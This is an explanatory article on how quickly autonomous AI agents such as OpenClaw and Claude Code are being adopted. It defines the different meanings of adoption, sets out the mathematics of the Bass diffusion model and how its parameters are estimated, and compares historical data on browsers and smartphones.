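# How fast autonomous AI agents are spreading compared with browsers, smartphones and open-source tools

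## What is being compared, and what counts as adoption

An autonomous agent is a program in which an AI model works in a loop towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser, a file system or a command line, with little step-by-step direction from a person. A chatbot answers a question and stops, whereas an agent asked to fix a faulty program will read the code, edit it, run the tests, read the errors and edit again until the tests pass. Programming agents became everyday commercial products during 2025. Around the end of that year, a free agent named OpenClaw, which runs errands for its owner through ordinary chat apps, brought agents to people who do not write software.

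Comparisons with earlier technology came quickly. *The Lobster in the Machine*, an enthusiastic article from UNU Campus Computing Centre with figures from March 2026, places OpenClaw in a line with Linux, the first iPhone and ChatGPT. Whether agents are spreading faster than browsers, smartphones and open-source tools did depends partly on the evidence and partly on what counts as adoption. The answer also matters for safety, because an agent can delete files and send messages in its owner's name, and people take time to form protective habits around new software.

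### How an agent works

Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, searched GitHub, the main website where programmers store and share code, for traces of coding agents, which write and change software. They define a coding agent as a large language model (the kind of AI model behind chatbots) that runs in a loop, has access to tools and tries to complete a given goal. A surrounding program, the harness, starts the loop by sending the model a description of the task. The model replies with text, which may contain a request to use a tool, written in a fixed format. If the harness finds a request, it may ask the user for permission before running the tool. It then adds the result to the record of the exchange and sends the whole record back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model reports that the task is complete.

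The model produces text and the harness acts on it, so the model never accesses files directly. The permission step is optional. Robbes and colleagues describe settings that range from a developer approving every action by hand to a harness accepting any tool request.

The border between agent and chatbot is blurry. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of usage data by a team working for OpenAI, reports that 60.3% of exchanges with Codex, the company's agent, used an external tool in the week before June 11, 2026, compared with 21.9% of exchanges with ChatGPT. Someone whose chatbot searched the web has technically used a model with a tool. Most statistics count a product's users regardless of what the product did for them.

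Two kinds of agent product matter here. Commercial coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot, come from companies that run the user accounts and so know how many people use them. Open agent frameworks are agent software whose code anyone may download, run and change. The categories overlap because some coding agents are open, the best known being OpenCode.

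OpenClaw is the main example of an open agent framework. According to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger built it as a "weekend project" and released it in November 2025. It runs on the user's computer. Users message it through any of 29 chat channels, including WhatsApp and Telegram, and supply the AI model, either a commercial service or one running on the same machine. According to OpenClaw's website, the agent can browse the web, read and write files and run commands, either with full access or inside a sandbox that limits what it can reach.

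OpenClaw's *Agent loop* documentation describes the same cycle as above. A message comes in, and the software assembles the context, queries the model, runs the tools, replies and saves a record. One run may last up to 48 hours by default. The agent can also start without a message. According to the UNU Campus Computing Centre, it reads a checklist every thirty minutes and decides whether anything on it calls for action.

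A non-profit foundation maintains OpenClaw and offers it for free. By default, an installation sends the foundation only a daily version check, which the user can turn off. So nobody has usage records for OpenClaw like those OpenAI has for Codex, and estimates of its spread have to rely on indirect counts.

### Five things that people call adoption

For a comparison with smartphones, adoption means the start of regular use by a person, a firm or a software project. Press reports and company announcements use the word more loosely, and may mean awareness (people have heard of the product), trial (they have run it once), regular use, deployment in an organisation (a firm approves and supports the product), or use without human approval (nobody confirms each step the agent takes). These need not happen in order. An enthusiast may let OpenClaw run unsupervised on the first evening, years before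 an employer approves such a product.

Awareness of a product can rise without any increase in its use. *AI Coding Agents* (2026), by the programming-tools company JetBrains, draws on the company's survey of more than 15,000 professional developers. Between January and May–July 2026, the share of developers who had heard of Google's coding agent Antigravity rose from 29% to 47%, while the share who used it at work stayed at 6%. Similarly, 42% of developers knew of the open-source agent OpenCode, but only 7% used it at work. Awareness is also nearly useless for detecting disadoption, which is giving up a product after adopting it. GitHub Copilot's use at work fell from 29% to 21% within a year, yet 79% of developers still knew of it.

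People who are more likely to try a tool can be less likely to keep using it. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) covers Microsoft engineers who could start using the company's agent Copilot CLI between January 5 and April 29, 2026. It counts opening the tool once as first use, and counts engineers as retained if they were active on at least 5 of the 14 days beginning with that first use. Engineers who had used the older Copilot in their code editor on more than 60 days of the preceding 13 weeks had 83% higher odds of trying the agent than engineers who had never used the older one. But past users of the older Copilot, light and heavy alike, had 12–15% lower odds of staying with the agent, perhaps because the older tool was already good enough for them.

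Even regular users differ in how much they use agents. JetBrains found in a survey that 90% of professional developers used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), JetBrains' write-up of the same survey, reports that developers said agents wrote about 47% of their code on average, but only about 22% of developers relied on agents for more than 80% of it. The 47% is rough because JetBrains calculated it from answer bands, and its averages for agent-written, AI-assisted and manual code add up to 112%. Anthropic measures time instead, and reports that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool.

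An organisation that decides to deploy an agent can later reverse that decision. Shortly after the Microsoft study's observation window closed, the company told its engineers that most of them would lose their Claude Code licences in about a month and should move to Copilot CLI. Open frameworks, by contrast, tend to have many enthusiastic individual users but no vendor for firms to contact. Osawa and Drew's *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success* described a volunteer-run project that had grown extremely fast and still had to choose between staying an experiment and becoming something companies could depend on. OpenClaw did not announce a platform for managing agents in sensitive environments until September 29, 2026, ten months after its first release.

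Use without approval grows partly out of habit. New users of Claude Code let it act without any confirmation in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which summarises research by Anthropic. Such use also depends on how the maker designs the product. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. For example, from August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several Anthropic plans stopped asking the user to approve each action and relied on an automated check instead, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A change of default like that can move a large share of users in a day, which an S-curve would not predict.

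### Unit, population and starting date

Any statement about speed rests on three choices, and writers often leave all three unstated.

One could measure adoption by counting people, firms, software projects or machines. Robbes and colleagues count projects, so a project with fifty contributors becomes an adopter once one of them leaves an agent's trace in it. A count of machines can overstate or understate the number of users. OpenClaw's website features one user who runs more than 15 agents on three computers, but the software also lets a whole team share one installation.

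The choice of population can change the answer even more. Johnston and colleagues found that Codex's weekly users grew more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026. But in the 28 days before their June cut-off, fewer than 1% of active users with personal accounts used Codex, compared with 17.3% of those with business accounts and nearly all of OpenAI's own staff. JetBrains' figure for professional developers at work was 16%. These figures are compatible, but a writer could choose among them to argue that agents are everywhere or that hardly anyone uses them.

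Microsoft's researchers had a list of every engineer who could have adopted the tool, which is rare in this field. Murphy-Hill and colleagues point out that researchers who infer use from public code cannot distinguish developers who do not use agents from those who hide the traces. For OpenClaw, it is not clear who should be on such a list, since everyone with a computer is surely too broad a group and everyone comfortable with a command line may soon be too narrow.

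The speed of adoption also depends on the start date chosen. Steinberger first published the software on November 24, 2025, under another name, and it became OpenClaw on January 30, 2026. UT Austin's *Eight Weeks from Side Project to Enterprise Security Problem* dates the launch to January. If OpenClaw had reached some total on March 2, 2026, it would have taken 98 days from first publication but only 31 from the renaming, making its growth look about three times as fast. The count could also start much earlier, with AutoGen, CrewAI and LangGraph, older open frameworks for building agents that required their users to write code. OpenClaw would then mark the point when a slow technology sped up. I would not call any of these dates wrong, but a comparison has to treat both sides alike, so it should not measure agents from OpenClaw's viral moment and browsers from the first web browser.

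### Rogers's account of diffusion

Diffusion is the spread of an innovation through a population over time. The best-known account of it is *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), by the American sociologist Everett Rogers. A few people adopt early and others learn from them, so the number of new adopters per month rises, then falls as fewer people are left to adopt. A plot of new adopters per month is bell-shaped, and the running total follows an S-curve that starts slowly, rises quickly and levels off.

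Rogers sorted adopters by how many standard deviations before or after the average date they adopted. The first 2.5% are innovators, the next 13.5% are early adopters, the next 34% are the early majority, the 34% after them are the late majority, and the last 16% are laggards. Early adopters like new things and tolerate faults, while the majority waits for proof that a new product works.

Coding agents show some sign of this. About 42% of developers whose main tool is Codex have agents write more than 80% of their code, compared with 32% of those whose main tool is Claude Code, which has more than twice as many users. JetBrains thinks Claude Code has gone mainstream and advanced users no longer make up most of its audience. It also notes that Codex has offered larger usage allowances, which alone could attract heavy users.

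These percentages are shares of everyone who will *eventually* adopt, a number nobody knows while the technology is still spreading. If all professional developers end up using Codex at work, the 16% who used it in mid-2026 bring it to the end of the early-adopter group. If only 32% ever do, Codex was already halfway to its final level and its fastest growth was over. Fitting the Bass model, which expresses Rogers's account as an equation, means estimating this eventual total along with the model's other parameters.

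A second difficulty is that the same adoption curve can have different causes. Peres, Muller and Mahajan (2010), in *Innovation diffusion and new product growth models*, define diffusion as a process driven by social influences, including ones that need no conversation, such as a product becoming more useful as more people own it. They also report a rival view, that people simply differ in income, need and patience. If incomes follow a typical lopsided distribution and prices fall, sales follow an S-curve even if nobody imitates anybody. For agents, the social explanation suggests watching whether current users bring in new ones, while the rival view suggests watching whether models become cheaper and installation easier.

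Rogers also named five attributes of an innovation that affect how fast it spreads, and an open agent framework does better on some than on others. *Relative advantage* is how much better the innovation is than what it replaces. OpenClaw can clear an inbox or check its owner in for a flight, which a text-only chatbot cannot do. *Compatibility* is the fit with existing habits, and OpenClaw is strong here because people talk to it in chat apps they already use. *Complexity* holds it back. One of its maintainers warned that for anyone who cannot run a command line it is "far too dangerous of a project for you to use safely", though InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reports that version 2.0 made installation simpler. *Trialability* is the ease of testing something before committing to it. The software is free to try, but a realistic test means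 handing over a real mailbox or calendar.

The last attribute is *observability*, how easily others can see the innovation at work, and it has the best evidence from agents. In the Microsoft study, engineers had 216% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI if more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same manager's manager had used it in the previous two weeks than if none had. The researchers compared engineers within the same week and the same broad division, which rules out some other explanations, but people in neighbouring teams do similar work and may have picked up the tool for that reason. An agent that answers in a group chat is at least as visible as one in a colleague's terminal.

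## The Bass model and how its numbers are estimated

Engineers at Microsoft were much more likely to try a coding agent when many of their close colleagues already used it. The Bass model is an equation for effects of this kind. Frank Bass, an American marketing researcher, introduced it in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* [sic] (1969) and tested it on past sales of eleven long-lasting consumer goods. The model has three numbers: the innovation coefficient p, the imitation coefficient q and the ceiling m, which is the number of people who will eventually adopt the product. Knowing all three is enough to draw the whole S-curve in advance, but while a product is still spreading, very different sets of numbers often fit its record about equally well.

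### From one assumption to an S-curve

Let F be the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t. It starts at 0 and ends at 1, and the number of adopters at any moment is m times F. Bass assumed that the chance that a person who has not yet adopted does so now is

p + qF

The p part stays the same however many people own the product. Marketing researchers usually attribute it to advertising and personal initiative. The qF part grows as the product spreads, because each person meets more people who have it. If p is 0.03 and q is 0.38 a year, and 20% of eventual adopters already own the product, the adoption rate for the other 80% is 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.2, or 0.106 a year. Each of them would have about a 10% chance of adopting in the next year if the share of owners stayed at 20%.

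The share of people who have still to adopt is 1 − F, so the rate of new adoption is

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The first factor rises over time and the second falls, so adoption speeds up while the growing influence of owners matters more, then slows down once few people remain to persuade.

To solve the equation, divide both sides by (p + qF)(1 − F), split the resulting fraction into two simpler ones and integrate from F = 0 at launch. This gives

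(1 + (q/p)F) / (1 − F) = e^((p+q)t)

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by p + q gives the time at which adoption reaches any chosen share. Solving for F instead gives the S-curve:

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)·e^(−(p+q)t))

Time enters only through (p + q)t, so the sum p + q sets the speed of the curve and the ratio q/p sets its shape. If one product has twice the p and twice the q of another, it reaches any given share of its eventual adopters in half the time. The coefficients also depend on the unit of time, and a yearly q of 0.38 is a monthly q of about 0.03. Coefficients for an agent measured in weeks and a television set measured in years therefore have to be converted to the same unit before they are compared.

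The right-hand side of the rate equation is a parabola in F, and it is highest at F = 1/2 − p/(2q). So the busiest moment always comes slightly before half of the eventual adopters have joined. Putting that value into the formula for time gives

peak time = ln(q/p) / (p + q)

If q is smaller than p, this time is negative, so adoption is fastest at launch and falls from there. *The Bass Model*, a technical note for marketing students by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, gives blockbuster films as an example.

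When p = 0, the equation becomes dF/dt = qF(1 − F), whose solution is the logistic curve:

F(t) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − F₀)/F₀)·e^(−qt))

Here F₀ is the share that has adopted at the start. It must be above zero, because people who adopt only by imitation need someone to imitate. The logistic curve is symmetrical, and adoption is fastest when F is exactly one half. While F is small, it grows almost exponentially at the rate q, and its growth rate barely depends on the size of the ceiling.

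### An example with average values

Writers usually quote p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year as typical values. These averages come from *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990), which pooled 213 fitted models from 15 articles, although many people credit a later review, *Diffusion of New Products* (Mahajan, Muller and Bass, 1995). The 213 fits do not represent 213 independent products because several researchers had used the same data, and the meta-analysis examined how much this overlap mattered.

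With these values, adoption reaches 10% of the ceiling after about 2.3 years, 50% after about 6.6 and 90% after about 11.8. The rate of new adoption peaks at about 6.2 years, when 46% of eventual adopters have joined and another 11% are joining per year. For most of the first two years, p accounts for more new adopters than q does, and after that imitation (q) accounts for more. Over the product's life, about a fifth of adopters come through p and the rest through q.

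The early dates depend heavily on p. Fitted values of p typically run from about 0.01 to 0.03, so the usual average is at the top of that range, perhaps because a few products with very high values pull it up. With p at 0.01 and q unchanged, adoption takes 4.3 years to reach 10%, and the peak comes at 9.3 years instead of 6.2.

The averages also come from products that succeeded. Lilien and colleagues warn that researchers know little about the sales patterns of failed innovations, so a forecast that borrows p and q from past products will make almost any new product look promising. They recommend including a probability of failure in the forecast.

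The Bass equation also has no term for the years that many products spend on the market before they start to spread quickly. As Peres and colleagues report, Golder and Tellis (1997) studied 31 successful product categories in the United States and looked for the takeoff, the point at which sales rise sharply. Categories introduced after the Second World War took six years on average to reach takeoff. Across the whole sample, adoption at that point was only 1.7% of market potential. A Bass curve with the average p and q passes 1.7% about six months after launch, so the average values probably describe products from takeoff onwards. For agents, measuring from OpenClaw's renaming leaves out the slow stage that the six-year average includes.

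### Fitting p, q and m

Bass estimated the three numbers with ordinary regression. Let N be the number of adopters so far, so that F = N/m. Then

new adopters per period = pm + (q − p)N − (q/m)N²

In the Bass model, the number of new adopters each year is a parabolic function of N, the total number of adopters at the end of the previous year. A researcher finds the parabola that best fits the data and calculates p, q and m from its three coefficients. The fitted ceiling, m, is the total at which the parabola falls to zero, because nobody is left to adopt.

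In *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, a survey of Bass-type models, Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that ordinary regression tends to underestimate q. Many researchers prefer nonlinear least squares, which fits the S-curve formula directly. A computer tries different values of p, q and m to make the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the recorded totals as small as possible.

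Maximum likelihood estimation treats each person's adoption as a random event and finds the parameter values that make the recorded adoptions most probable. Schmittlein and Mahajan proposed it for the Bass model in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for an Innovation Diffusion Model of New Product Acceptance* (1982). The method performed better than ordinary regression on data for eight products, and it also gives standard errors, which show how precise each estimate is.

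Bayesian methods start with a range of plausible values, often taken from similar products, and adjust it as new data arrive. Sultan and colleagues proposed one that combines their averages with a new product's first sales. It gives sensible-looking estimates from the first months, but with so little data they mostly reflect the starting values.

According to Lilien and colleagues, maximum likelihood needs a launch date, but the regression on past totals does not. This gives the regression a practical advantage for software such as OpenClaw, which has two defensible starting dates.

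### Why early data say little about the ceiling

In the parabola above, N is small compared with m at first, so the N² term is close to zero. The other two terms contain the ceiling, m, only in the product pm. We can therefore estimate pm, the number of adopters per year at the outset, and q − p, the initial growth rate, from early sales, but those sales hardly constrain m itself.

For example, two invented products, A and B, have different parameters. Product A has p = 0.03, q = 0.38 and a ceiling m of 1 million, and product B has p = 0.015, q = 0.365 and a ceiling of 2 million. Both have pm = 30,000 and q − p = 0.35.

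| Years since launch | Adopters of product A | Adopters of product B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35,800 | 35,800 |
| 2 | 85,100 | 86,000 |
| 3 | 150,500 | 154,900 |
| 4 | 233,200 | 247,200 |
| 6 | 439,200 | 514,600 |
| In the end | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

After three years, almost halfway to product A's peak, the two products' totals differ by 3%. Few statistics on new products are accurate enough to detect a difference that small, even though one product will end up twice as large as the other.

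Baek, Farias and colleagues proved in *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (2020) that some of the instability in Bass estimates would remain under any unbiased method, meaning one that is right on average. Researchers had long blamed the instability on their methods. The proof treats adoptions as random events that follow the Bass rates and assumes that q and pm are known exactly. Even then, the typical error in the estimated ceiling, m, is about as large as the ceiling itself until the number of adopters reaches roughly m^(2/3). For a ceiling of 1 million, that is around 10,000 people. If nearly all adoption comes from imitation, reaching that number takes about two-thirds of the time to the peak in new adoptions.

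The wait is shorter when more people adopt without being influenced. With the average values of p and q, a product with a ceiling of 1 million passes 10,000 adopters in about four months, so this theorem alone would not rule out an early forecast. But the theorem accounts only for random variation in when people adopt. Real data are also affected by miscounted users, seasonal swings and price changes, and the table shows how small an error can hide a ceiling.

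Baek and colleagues also found that q is much easier to estimate than m. Their fits to sales of products on Amazon, and to the spread of COVID-19, which a closely related equation describes, behaved as the theorem predicts. Langrené and colleagues' survey includes a more hopeful result from Venkatesan and others (2004), who found that a genetic algorithm, which searches by repeatedly combining and varying its best guesses, gave good estimates from data that stopped before the peak. Both findings can be true, because data that stop just before the peak may already run well past the two-thirds point. A better search method can find the best-fitting curve more reliably, but it cannot add information to the data.

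In *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, Van Den Bulte and Lilien (1997) noted that in published studies the fitted ceiling is often close to the last observed total, and that q tends to fall as researchers add later data. To measure how much the estimates change, they refitted the model to twelve innovations, adding observations step by step. On average, when observed penetration rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5%, q fell by about 10% and p rose by about 15%.

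The same drift appeared in simulations where the Bass model was exactly true, so a wrong model cannot be the only cause. Van Den Bulte and Lilien attribute it to data that vary too little to estimate several unknowns at once. In conditions typical of marketing studies, estimates of m and p can be 20% too low and estimates of q 30% too high. The bias is larger when the data are noisy, when there are few data points and when adoption is still far from its ceiling, all of which are true of open agents.

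With those errors, the fitted curve for the average product has p = 0.024, q = 0.494 and a ceiling 20% below the true one. It gets the peak almost right, placing it after 5.8 years instead of 6.2, with nearly the right number of new adopters. But it reaches 90% of its own ceiling about a year and a half too early and misses a fifth of all adopters.

The bias does not always run in the same direction, so a forecaster cannot correct it simply by raising the fitted ceiling. Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found this using a more flexible model in which people differ in how inclined they are to buy. The Bass model is a special case of it, so they could measure how skewed the data are relative to a Bass curve. With more right skew, which means a longer tail of late adopters, estimates of p and the ceiling fall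 and q rises as data are added. With more left skew, the reverse happens. The pattern held in simulated data and in twelve real adoption series. Nobody knows the skew of a product's full adoption curve while most of it lies in the future, so there is no safe correction to apply in advance.

A more flexible model does not solve the problem either. Van Den Bulte and Lilien found that adding parameters made the drift larger for six innovations. Bemmaor and Lee's flexible model forecast real data better than the Bass model one period ahead, but its accuracy fell faster at two and three periods ahead. A more flexible model can fit recent data more closely, including its random variation.

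The Bass model did especially badly on mobile phones. In *Comparing Adoption Patterns*, Dekimpe, Parker and Sarvary (1996) fitted it to subscriptions from 1979 to 1992 in the 57 countries with at least three data points. Almost 95% of the fits had the wrong sign or were statistically insignificant, and twelve countries got a negative ceiling. The estimated ceiling was 217 million subscribers for Morocco, which had fewer than 30 million people, and 14 million for the United States, which passed that number soon afterwards. The fits for four countries, including the United States, looked statistically acceptable, but Dekimpe and colleagues did not consider any of the 57 results reasonable.

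Sources disagree about how many data points a forecaster needs. Lilien and colleagues say that nonlinear regression can run on four. Dekimpe and colleagues cite earlier work requiring ten or more, or data that extend past the point of fastest growth. They also quote a 1990 review, co-written by Bass, which called estimating the model "primarily of historical interest". On the evidence above, four observations are enough to produce an estimate but not a good one.

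Both groups recommend setting the ceiling from outside evidence and using the sales data only to estimate the other coefficients. Lilien and colleagues suggest surveying people about what they intend to buy in the long run. Dekimpe and colleagues set the ceiling for mobile phones by counting people who could read, lived in towns and could afford basic telephone service. This approach fits Baek and colleagues' finding that the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the ceiling. The ceiling is still a guess, but others can see and dispute it. For coding agents, the obvious candidate is the number of professional developers, but OpenClaw has no such ready-made population.

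Setting the ceiling from outside data also makes comparisons fairer. Dekimpe and colleagues imagine that the United States and Belgium have the same number of phone subscriptions every year. The Bass model would give the same p, q and m for both, although Belgium has less than a twentieth of the American population and a far larger share of Belgians would have subscribed. Comparing raw user counts for agents and early browsers is misleading in the same way, because far more people have internet access now.

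### What the basic model leaves out

The basic model counts first-time adopters of a single product and does not subtract people who stop using it. Researchers have extended it to cover most of what it leaves out, but the extended versions have more numbers to estimate.

The omission that matters most for agents is disadoption. Libai, Muller and Peres added customer losses to the model in 2009. Langrené and colleagues describe a later version, by Guarnera and Sebastiani, which subtracts a fixed fraction μ of current adopters in each period. Leaving aside its random term, it reads

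dN/dt = (p + qN/m)(m − N) − μN

Peres and colleagues cite an estimate that American companies lost about 20% of their customers a year in the 1990s, though many of those customers switched to a competitor and kept using the same kind of product. If μ is 0.2 and p and q have their average values, the number of users levels off at about 54% of m. The growth rate is still a quadratic function of N, so the count of current users follows an ordinary Bass curve exactly, with p = 0.055, q = 0.21 and a lower ceiling. A researcher therefore needs records of individual users, like those Microsoft had for its engineers, to tell a product with heavy turnover from one with a smaller market and loyal users.

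Neither version can produce a decline, because in both the total only rises and levels off. But GitHub Copilot's use at work fell while other agents grew. Explaining that requires competing products. Peres and colleagues give a general equation for several brands, in which the new adopters of brand i per period are

(pᵢ + qᵢNᵢ/m + the sum over rival brands j of δᵢⱼNⱼ/m) × (m − N)

N is the total for all brands, and δᵢⱼ measures how strongly users of brand j lead others to choose brand i. If rivals' users help a brand exactly as much as its own users do, the equations for all brands add up to one Bass model for the whole category. This is a reason to fit the model to coding agents as a group before fitting it to Codex or Claude Code. The equation describes competition for new customers only, so modeling switching between brands requires further terms.

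Competition can also enlarge a market. Peres and colleagues describe an instant-camera study, made for Polaroid's lawsuit against Kodak, which found that Kodak took about 30% of its customers from Polaroid's potential buyers, but that about two-thirds of Polaroid's sales would not have happened without Kodak in the market. Altinkemer and Shen (2008) modeled two competing firms and successive product generations together.

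The Norton–Bass model of 1987 is the standard extension of the Bass model to successive generations of a product. Each generation has its own ceiling and an S-curve that starts at its launch. As a new generation spreads, it attracts new customers and also takes over users of the old one, whose user base starts to shrink. Norton and Bass found that p and q stay the same from one generation to the next while the ceiling grows. If this held for agents, the coefficients of older agent frameworks would be a good guide to OpenClaw's.

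Other evidence suggests that diffusion has become faster over the decades. According to Peres and colleagues, Van den Bulte found that diffusion of 31 household and electronic products sped up by about 2% a year between 1946 and 1980. If that trend had continued, a product launched thirty years after another would spread about 1.8 times as fast for that reason alone. *Innovation Diffusion*, a history of the field by Muller and Peres, describes an attempt to reconcile the two findings. In twelve product categories, p and q stayed constant across generations while the time to takeoff became shorter, and the passage of time explained the change better than the arrival of a new generation.

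The basic model also leaves out repeat use, so a person who tries an agent once counts the same as one who runs it all day. The Norton–Bass model allows for repeat purchases but mixes them with first purchases, so Bass and Bass separated the two in 2001. Lilien and colleagues also mention models in which people move through stages, from awareness to interest to adoption to recommending the product. These models suit agents well because far more people know about agents than use them regularly, but the models need data for every stage.

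Bass, Krishnan and Jain added price and advertising to the model in 1994, in what they called the Generalized Bass Model. It multiplies the adoption chance, p + qF, by a factor that rises when the price falls or advertising increases. The factor depends only on percentage changes, so a steady price fall of, say, 10% a year makes it constant, and the result is an ordinary Bass curve with larger p and q. This explains why the original model fitted household goods well without price data. It also means that the p and q of past products already include the effect of their falling prices. A free program such as OpenClaw has no purchase price to cut, but its users still pay for the AI model that runs it, and that cost may fall at quite a different pace from the prices of past products.

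## How browsers, smartphones and open-source tools spread

The usual averages for p and q come mostly from household goods that people buy once and keep for years. Browsers, smartphones and open-source programs are more like AI agents, because people update them, switch between them and often pay nothing for the software. Dated records exist for all three, but they measure different things, such as downloads, shares of web traffic, phone sales and numbers of active developers.

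### Browsers

Mosaic was the first web browser to spread widely. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois gave it away to noncommercial users. According to the University of Illinois, the version for Unix workstations came out in April 1993 and the Windows and Macintosh versions in December. The university reports more than a million downloads within a year of release, twice that number by 1995, and 70,000 new users a month.

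NCSA gives a far lower figure for the early months, more than 5,000 copies a month in December 1993. At about that rate, Mosaic would have had at most about 50,000 downloads by the end of 1993. It would then have needed more than 200,000 a month to reach a million by April 1994, about three times the rate the university reports for later. Mosaic, like OpenClaw, has two defensible starting dates, but the numbers fit together better if the year starts in December 1993, because a million downloads in twelve months is about 83,000 a month.

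Netscape Navigator soon overtook Mosaic. Netscape's chief executive testified that the commercial release was on December 15, 1994, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, but people were using the browser before then. In October 1994, Behlendorf (1994) reported on a mailing list that Netscape's browser accounted for 13% of one day's visits to his site's home page, and the various versions of NCSA's Mosaic for 57%. The following July, Cunningham (1995) reported that Netscape accounted for 66% of two months of traffic at academic sites in Hawaii, and Mosaic for 13%. The two sets of figures come from different sites, so they show only roughly when Netscape took the lead.

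Navigator had 38 million users by June 1996, according to a market study that Netscape cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Netscape Navigates to the Top in Browser Popularity Survey*. That is about 2 million new users a month since its commercial release. Mosaic had only about 2 million downloads by 1995, so most of those 38 million people probably first used the web through Netscape. Navigator took users from Mosaic, but it grew mainly as the web grew.

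Microsoft's Internet Explorer has the best-documented series, because the spread of browsers became an issue in the American government's antitrust case against Microsoft. The court's findings of fact, which the U.S. Department of Justice (2006) has put online, give shares of all browser use:

| Date | Navigator | Explorer | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | above 80% | about 5% | Estimates that Microsoft executives cited |
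| January 1997 | 77% | 20% | Advertising logs |
| November 1997 | 55% | 36% | Estimates that Microsoft executives cited |
| August 1998 | 48% | 49% | Advertising logs |

The advertising logs came from AdKnowledge, a company that placed advertisements on websites. On one day each month, it recorded which browser displayed each advertisement. The logs missed some visits by customers of the internet provider AOL, most of whom used Explorer, so Explorer's true share in the third quarter of 1998 was probably about five percent higher.

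Millions of people used Navigator every day, but estimates made at the time of its market share in early 1997 differed by about 20 percentage points. Its share was about 75% in advertising logs, 70% according to Microsoft (1997), and about 55% in a survey that Microsoft's economist preferred. The survey implied that Explorer was taking users from minor browsers and not from Navigator. The judge gave the survey no weight, because many respondents had misunderstood the questions and Microsoft's own staff had estimated Navigator's share at more than 80% the previous August.

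The court also looked at new users separately. Of the people who started using a browser in the second half of 1997, 57% used Explorer and 39% used Navigator, although Navigator still led in total use. A product's share of all use moves towards its share of new use, so Microsoft watched the share of new use closely as an earlier signal. By the end of 1998, Explorer was on more American PCs than Netscape's browsers, 33.8 million against 32.0 million, according to ClickZ's *MS Explorer Passes Navigator*.

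*Economic and Technical Drivers of Technology Choices* (Bresnahan and Yin, 2005) found that distribution with new computers had a larger effect than technical improvements on which brand of browser people used and how soon they moved to new versions. The court reached a similar view of Explorer's rapid growth from Microsoft's internal documents. By late 1996 an average user could not see a significant difference in quality between Explorer and Navigator. Explorer's share was already accelerating months before version 4.0, the first to win many reviews against Navigator, and one internal review called even that version "fundamentally not compelling". The judge still thought the improvements were necessary, because Explorer would have gained much less without them.

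Preinstalled browsers had a large advantage even though people could download rivals free. In *Information Acquisition and Consumer Choice*, an unfinished draft, Bresnahan, Landvoigt and Yin (2011) tested three explanations: downloading took effort, the alternatives were hardly better, or people did not know what the newer versions offered. In their model, people learn about the latest version only now and then, and only then decide whether switching is worth the trouble. They compared people's answers about their own browser with the correct ones and treated mistakes as a sign of poor information. They found that the effort of learning about new versions mattered far more than the other two factors.

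In Bass's terms, a browser that comes with a new computer mostly adds to p, because the buyer adopts it without influence from other users. Its spread follows computer sales. A coding agent that comes with a popular code editor could spread the same way, whereas people have to find and install OpenClaw themselves.

### Smartphones

*An Empirical Analysis of Smartphone Diffusions in a Global Context* (Cho, 2015) cites figures from the research firm Gartner showing that worldwide smartphone sales rose from 32 million in the first quarter of 2008 to 250 million in the third quarter of 2013. Over the same period, smartphones rose from 10.9% to 54.9% of all mobile phones sold. The share of people who owned a smartphone was lower, because most people do not buy a phone every quarter.

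The series starts after smartphones were already in use. In early 2008 most of them ran systems from Nokia, BlackBerry or Microsoft. Apple had introduced iOS in 2007, and Google introduced Android in 2008. By the third quarter of 2013, iOS and Android together had 94.4% of the market.

Cho fitted the Bass model to quarterly sales of iOS and Android phones in nine developed and six developing countries, from the first quarter of 2008 to the third quarter of 2013. The estimates are quarterly rates, and the last column converts them into years from launch to the fastest growth:

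| Platform and countries | p per quarter | q per quarter | Implied peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android, developed | 0.0061 | 0.2251 | 3.9 years |
| iOS, developed | 0.0034 | 0.1471 | 6.3 years |
| Android, developing | 0.0014 | 0.3781 | 3.7 years |
| iOS, developing | 0.0005 | 0.1623 | 8.9 years |

For Android in developed countries, the time until new adoptions peak is ln(q/p)/(p + q) = ln(0.2251/0.0061)/0.2312, which is 15.6 quarters, or 3.9 years. Multiplying the quarterly rates by four gives a yearly p of 0.024 and a yearly q of 0.90. The p is close to the usual average of 0.03, but the q is more than twice the usual 0.38. So Android grew quickly because of imitation, at least as the model measures it.

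Cho fixed the ceiling at the largest number of mobile phone subscribers instead of estimating it from the sales data, as Dekimpe and colleagues had recommended setting ceilings from outside evidence. This makes the estimates of p and q more stable, but the ceiling seems too high for a single platform. The equations allow each platform to reach every subscriber, although someone who buys an iPhone usually doesn't also buy an Android phone. If both curves for developed countries start at the same moment, they add up to more than 100% of subscribers in less than five years. The curves are better read as descriptions of growth up to 2013 than as forecasts.

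The data also count sales rather than owners. Some buyers were replacing a smartphone they already had, so smartphones probably spread more slowly than the estimates suggest.

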